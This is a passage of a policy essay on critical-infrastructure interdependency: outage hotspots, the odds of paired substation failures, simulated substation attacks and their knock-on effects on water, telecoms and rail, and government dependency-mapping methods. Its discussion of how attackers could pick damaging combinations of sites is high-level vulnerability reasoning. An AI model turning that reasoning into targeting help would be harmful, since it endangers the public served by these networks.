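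If hotspots were random from year to year, a county would have a one in a billion chance of being a hotspot nine years in a row. Several counties were, so the pattern is not random. Some of it must reflect population, because counties with more customers have more who can lose service. Ganbold and colleagues also ranked counties within their own states, and 16 were persistent hotspots on both lists, but the within-state ranking still favors large counties.

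The score overstates outages that utilities repair gradually. If 100,000 customers lose power and the utility reconnects them at a steady pace over ten hours, the outage totals 500,000 customer-hours, but the formula gives a million.

Ganbold and colleagues grouped the hotspots into regions and simulated cascades between power and communication networks in each. Three regions accounted for 54.4% of the total impact, but the calculation gave more weight to persistent regions, which favours that result. Communication equipment failed at 2.5 times the rate of power equipment in the high-impact simulations. They found that the equipment most worth hardening differed from the equipment that ranks highest by links or shortest paths.

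A utility preparing for storms should probably prefer the list based on outages, because storms tend to return to the same places, but an attacker has no reason to choose the counties with the worst weather. A site that appears on both lists is a good place to invest first.

### Combinations that nature rarely tries

If every substation in an area failed for one day every ten years, independently of the others, two particular substations would fail on the same day about once in 36,500 years. An average control area in Hines and colleagues' study has about 268,000 pairs of nodes, so some pair would fail together roughly every 50 days. Most of those pairs would be harmless. Incident records would therefore contain many double failures but would be very unlikely to include the one that blacks out a city, which an attacker could choose to cause.

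Real failures are not independent. Storms, for example, disable neighbouring sites together. Incident records are therefore better for identifying dangerous pairs of neighbouring sites than dangerous pairs a hundred miles apart. Two distant sites that share a contractor or a software supplier may never have failed together.

The effects on other sectors are especially hard to predict from experience. *Stochastic Counterfactual Risk Analysis for the Vulnerability Assessment of Cyber‐Physical Attacks* simulates attacks on British electricity distribution substations and counts the people who would lose each service.

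| Service | People affected across the simulated attacks |
|---|---|
| Telecommunications | 0.3 to 1.5 million |
| Fresh water | 0.2 to 1.1 million |
| Waste water | 0 to 3.9 million |
| Rail | 0 to 0.2 million |

The number of people without electricity rose fairly predictably with the number of substations attacked. Effects on waste water and rail depended much more on whether an important site happened to be in the affected area. Several attacks with no effect on waste water would therefore not show that the dependency was unimportant, because the next combination of substations could affect nearly 4 million people. Rail disruption also reached people outside the attacked area, because many people live in one place and work in another.

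Optimisation can search for damaging combinations of failures before they happen. *Modeling and solving cascading failures across interdependent infrastructure systems* (2024) looks for the set of assets whose loss would most reduce service across several networks. But it assumes that the dependencies between types of asset are known and fixed. If every hospital is modelled as depending on the grid in the same way, a hospital with three days of fuel is treated the same as one with three hours. The search may then miss the combination that would do the most damage in practice.

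The gaps in the records do not confirm the abstract models either. Buldyrev and colleagues' model predicts that two dependent networks will look almost as robust as one until they are close to the threshold for sudden collapse. Thousands of small incidents without such a collapse are therefore consistent with the model, but they are also consistent with a pair of networks that has no threshold.

Engineers can test the model's assumptions without waiting for a collapse. The most important assumption, that a power node fails when it loses its communication node, apparently did not hold for the Rome distributor or the Polish wind farms. A utility could disconnect the data link at a sample of its own sites, under supervision, and count how many keep working. It would learn more about its exposure this way than from more newspaper reports.

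### How governments map dependencies

A government that wants to protect more than one sector needs to know which services depend on which. *Systemic criticality* describes a German method that ranks whole sectors by combining survey answers with closeness centrality, a measure of how few steps separate a sector from all the others. The method gives electricity about 80 times the cascade potential of domestic shipping. The ranking seems believable, and it agrees with the Dutch data about the importance of energy. But it was already obvious that electricity matters more than domestic shipping, and a sector score cannot show which substations or suppliers to protect. The method also leaves the cut-off between more and less critical sectors to political judgement.

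Stergiopoulos and colleagues work with individual organisations. Owners estimate the chance *L* that a failure will pass along each dependency and its impact *I*, on a scale from 1 to 9. The risk at the end of a chain of *n* dependencies is

$$R_n=L_1L_2\cdots L_n\,I_n$$

and the risk of the whole chain is the sum of the risks at each step. When nobody knows the probabilities, the method assumes that every failure passes along the chain. For five dependencies with an impact of 5 each, the total is then 25. If the true probability at each step were 30%, it would be about 2.1. Unknown chains would therefore look nearly twelve times as dangerous as they are, and a ministry could end up spending most on the dependencies it understands least.

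The method includes time, which most maps leave out. A dependency that reaches its maximum impact of 9 after 24 hours scores about 3.7 after three hours if the harm grows slowly, 5.4 if it grows steadily and 6.1 if it grows fast. These scores are useful for deciding who needs a generator first, although a score of 6 does not mean twice the harm of a score of 3.

In the United States, national laboratories such as Argonne, where Petit and Lewis studied dependencies, do much of the detailed work. Federal News Network reported in November 2026 that the Energy Department was also using AI to model dependencies. AI could help most with the tedious work of matching records from companies that describe the same pump or cable differently. It could also fill gaps with plausible guesses. Officials should label each dependency as confirmed by the owner, inferred from documents or estimated by a model,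 so that nobody spends money on a link that does not exist.

The European Union's Critical Entities Resilience Directive of 2022 gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify critical organisations in 11 sectors, including energy, transport, health and water. Governments must consider how many people use a service, how far other sectors depend on it, how severe and long a disruption could be, and what alternatives exist. These criteria are better than a count of links or customers, but governments apply them to one organisation at a time, so they can miss pairs whose joint failure would be dangerous, as CIP-014 can.

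Digital services are especially hard to list. Klaver and Luiijf note that some of the most important ones belong to companies outside the traditional sectors or outside the country. They also note that most EU states do not treat their population, land and company registers as critical information infrastructure. The small contractors that set up controls for water plants could be just as easy to overlook.

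### Who can check a secret map?

The missing data are mostly mundane details such as how long each site's batteries last, which substation supplies it, who maintains its controls, and how quickly a spare part would arrive. A hospital knows how much fuel it has, and the power company knows which substation supplies the hospital, but both may be unaware that they use the same telephone exchange. Stergiopoulos and colleagues point out that owners may not know or care about threats that reach them through other infrastructure.

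Researchers have even less data. Buch, Kreibich and Cominola (2026), in *Developing an impact database of climate-related damage to critical infrastructure*, call the lack of free and consistent data a main obstacle. They are using language models to extract disruptions and their knock-on effects from newspapers and scientific papers, covering two decades in Europe, and users can trace each entry to its source. This could produce a database like the Dutch one but much larger, and at lower cost. It would reproduce the newspapers' biases, and it covers floods, storms, droughts, heatwaves and wildfires but not attacks.

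Attackers can use the same tools to read the same newspapers. Shreedhar and colleagues found nearly all the relevant Dutch and French substations on a volunteer-made map, so hiding locations offers little protection. Backup times, shared contractors and the results of combination studies are harder to find and deserve more protection. A file that combines them for a whole country would be more dangerous than any of its source records, and the officials who compile it should expect intelligence services to try to steal it.

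Outsiders cannot test a secret ranking, as with the claim about nine American substations, so an error in it can direct money to the wrong sites for years. EU governments tell the European Commission how many critical organisations they have identified in each sector, and generally have to name only those that serve six or more member states. This protects the list, but the Commission cannot tell from a count whether the right organisations are on it.

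Governments could publish the accuracy of a map without publishing the map. Suppose cleared inspectors visit 100 randomly chosen sites and find that the map has the right power supply and backup time for 90 of them. The true accuracy is probably between 83% and 94%, and announcing that result would not identify any site. Officials could also record in advance which systems should fail, according to the map, when a given substation loses power, then compare that list with what happens in ordinary outages.

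Both tests check dependencies one at a time. To check combinations, a second cleared team could use its own model to look for the worst attacks that the first team's ranking leaves open, and the government could publish the remaining damage in person-days. Each owner would need to see only the part of the map covering its own suppliers. That would be enough for a hospital to learn that its generator and its fuel depot depend on the same substation.
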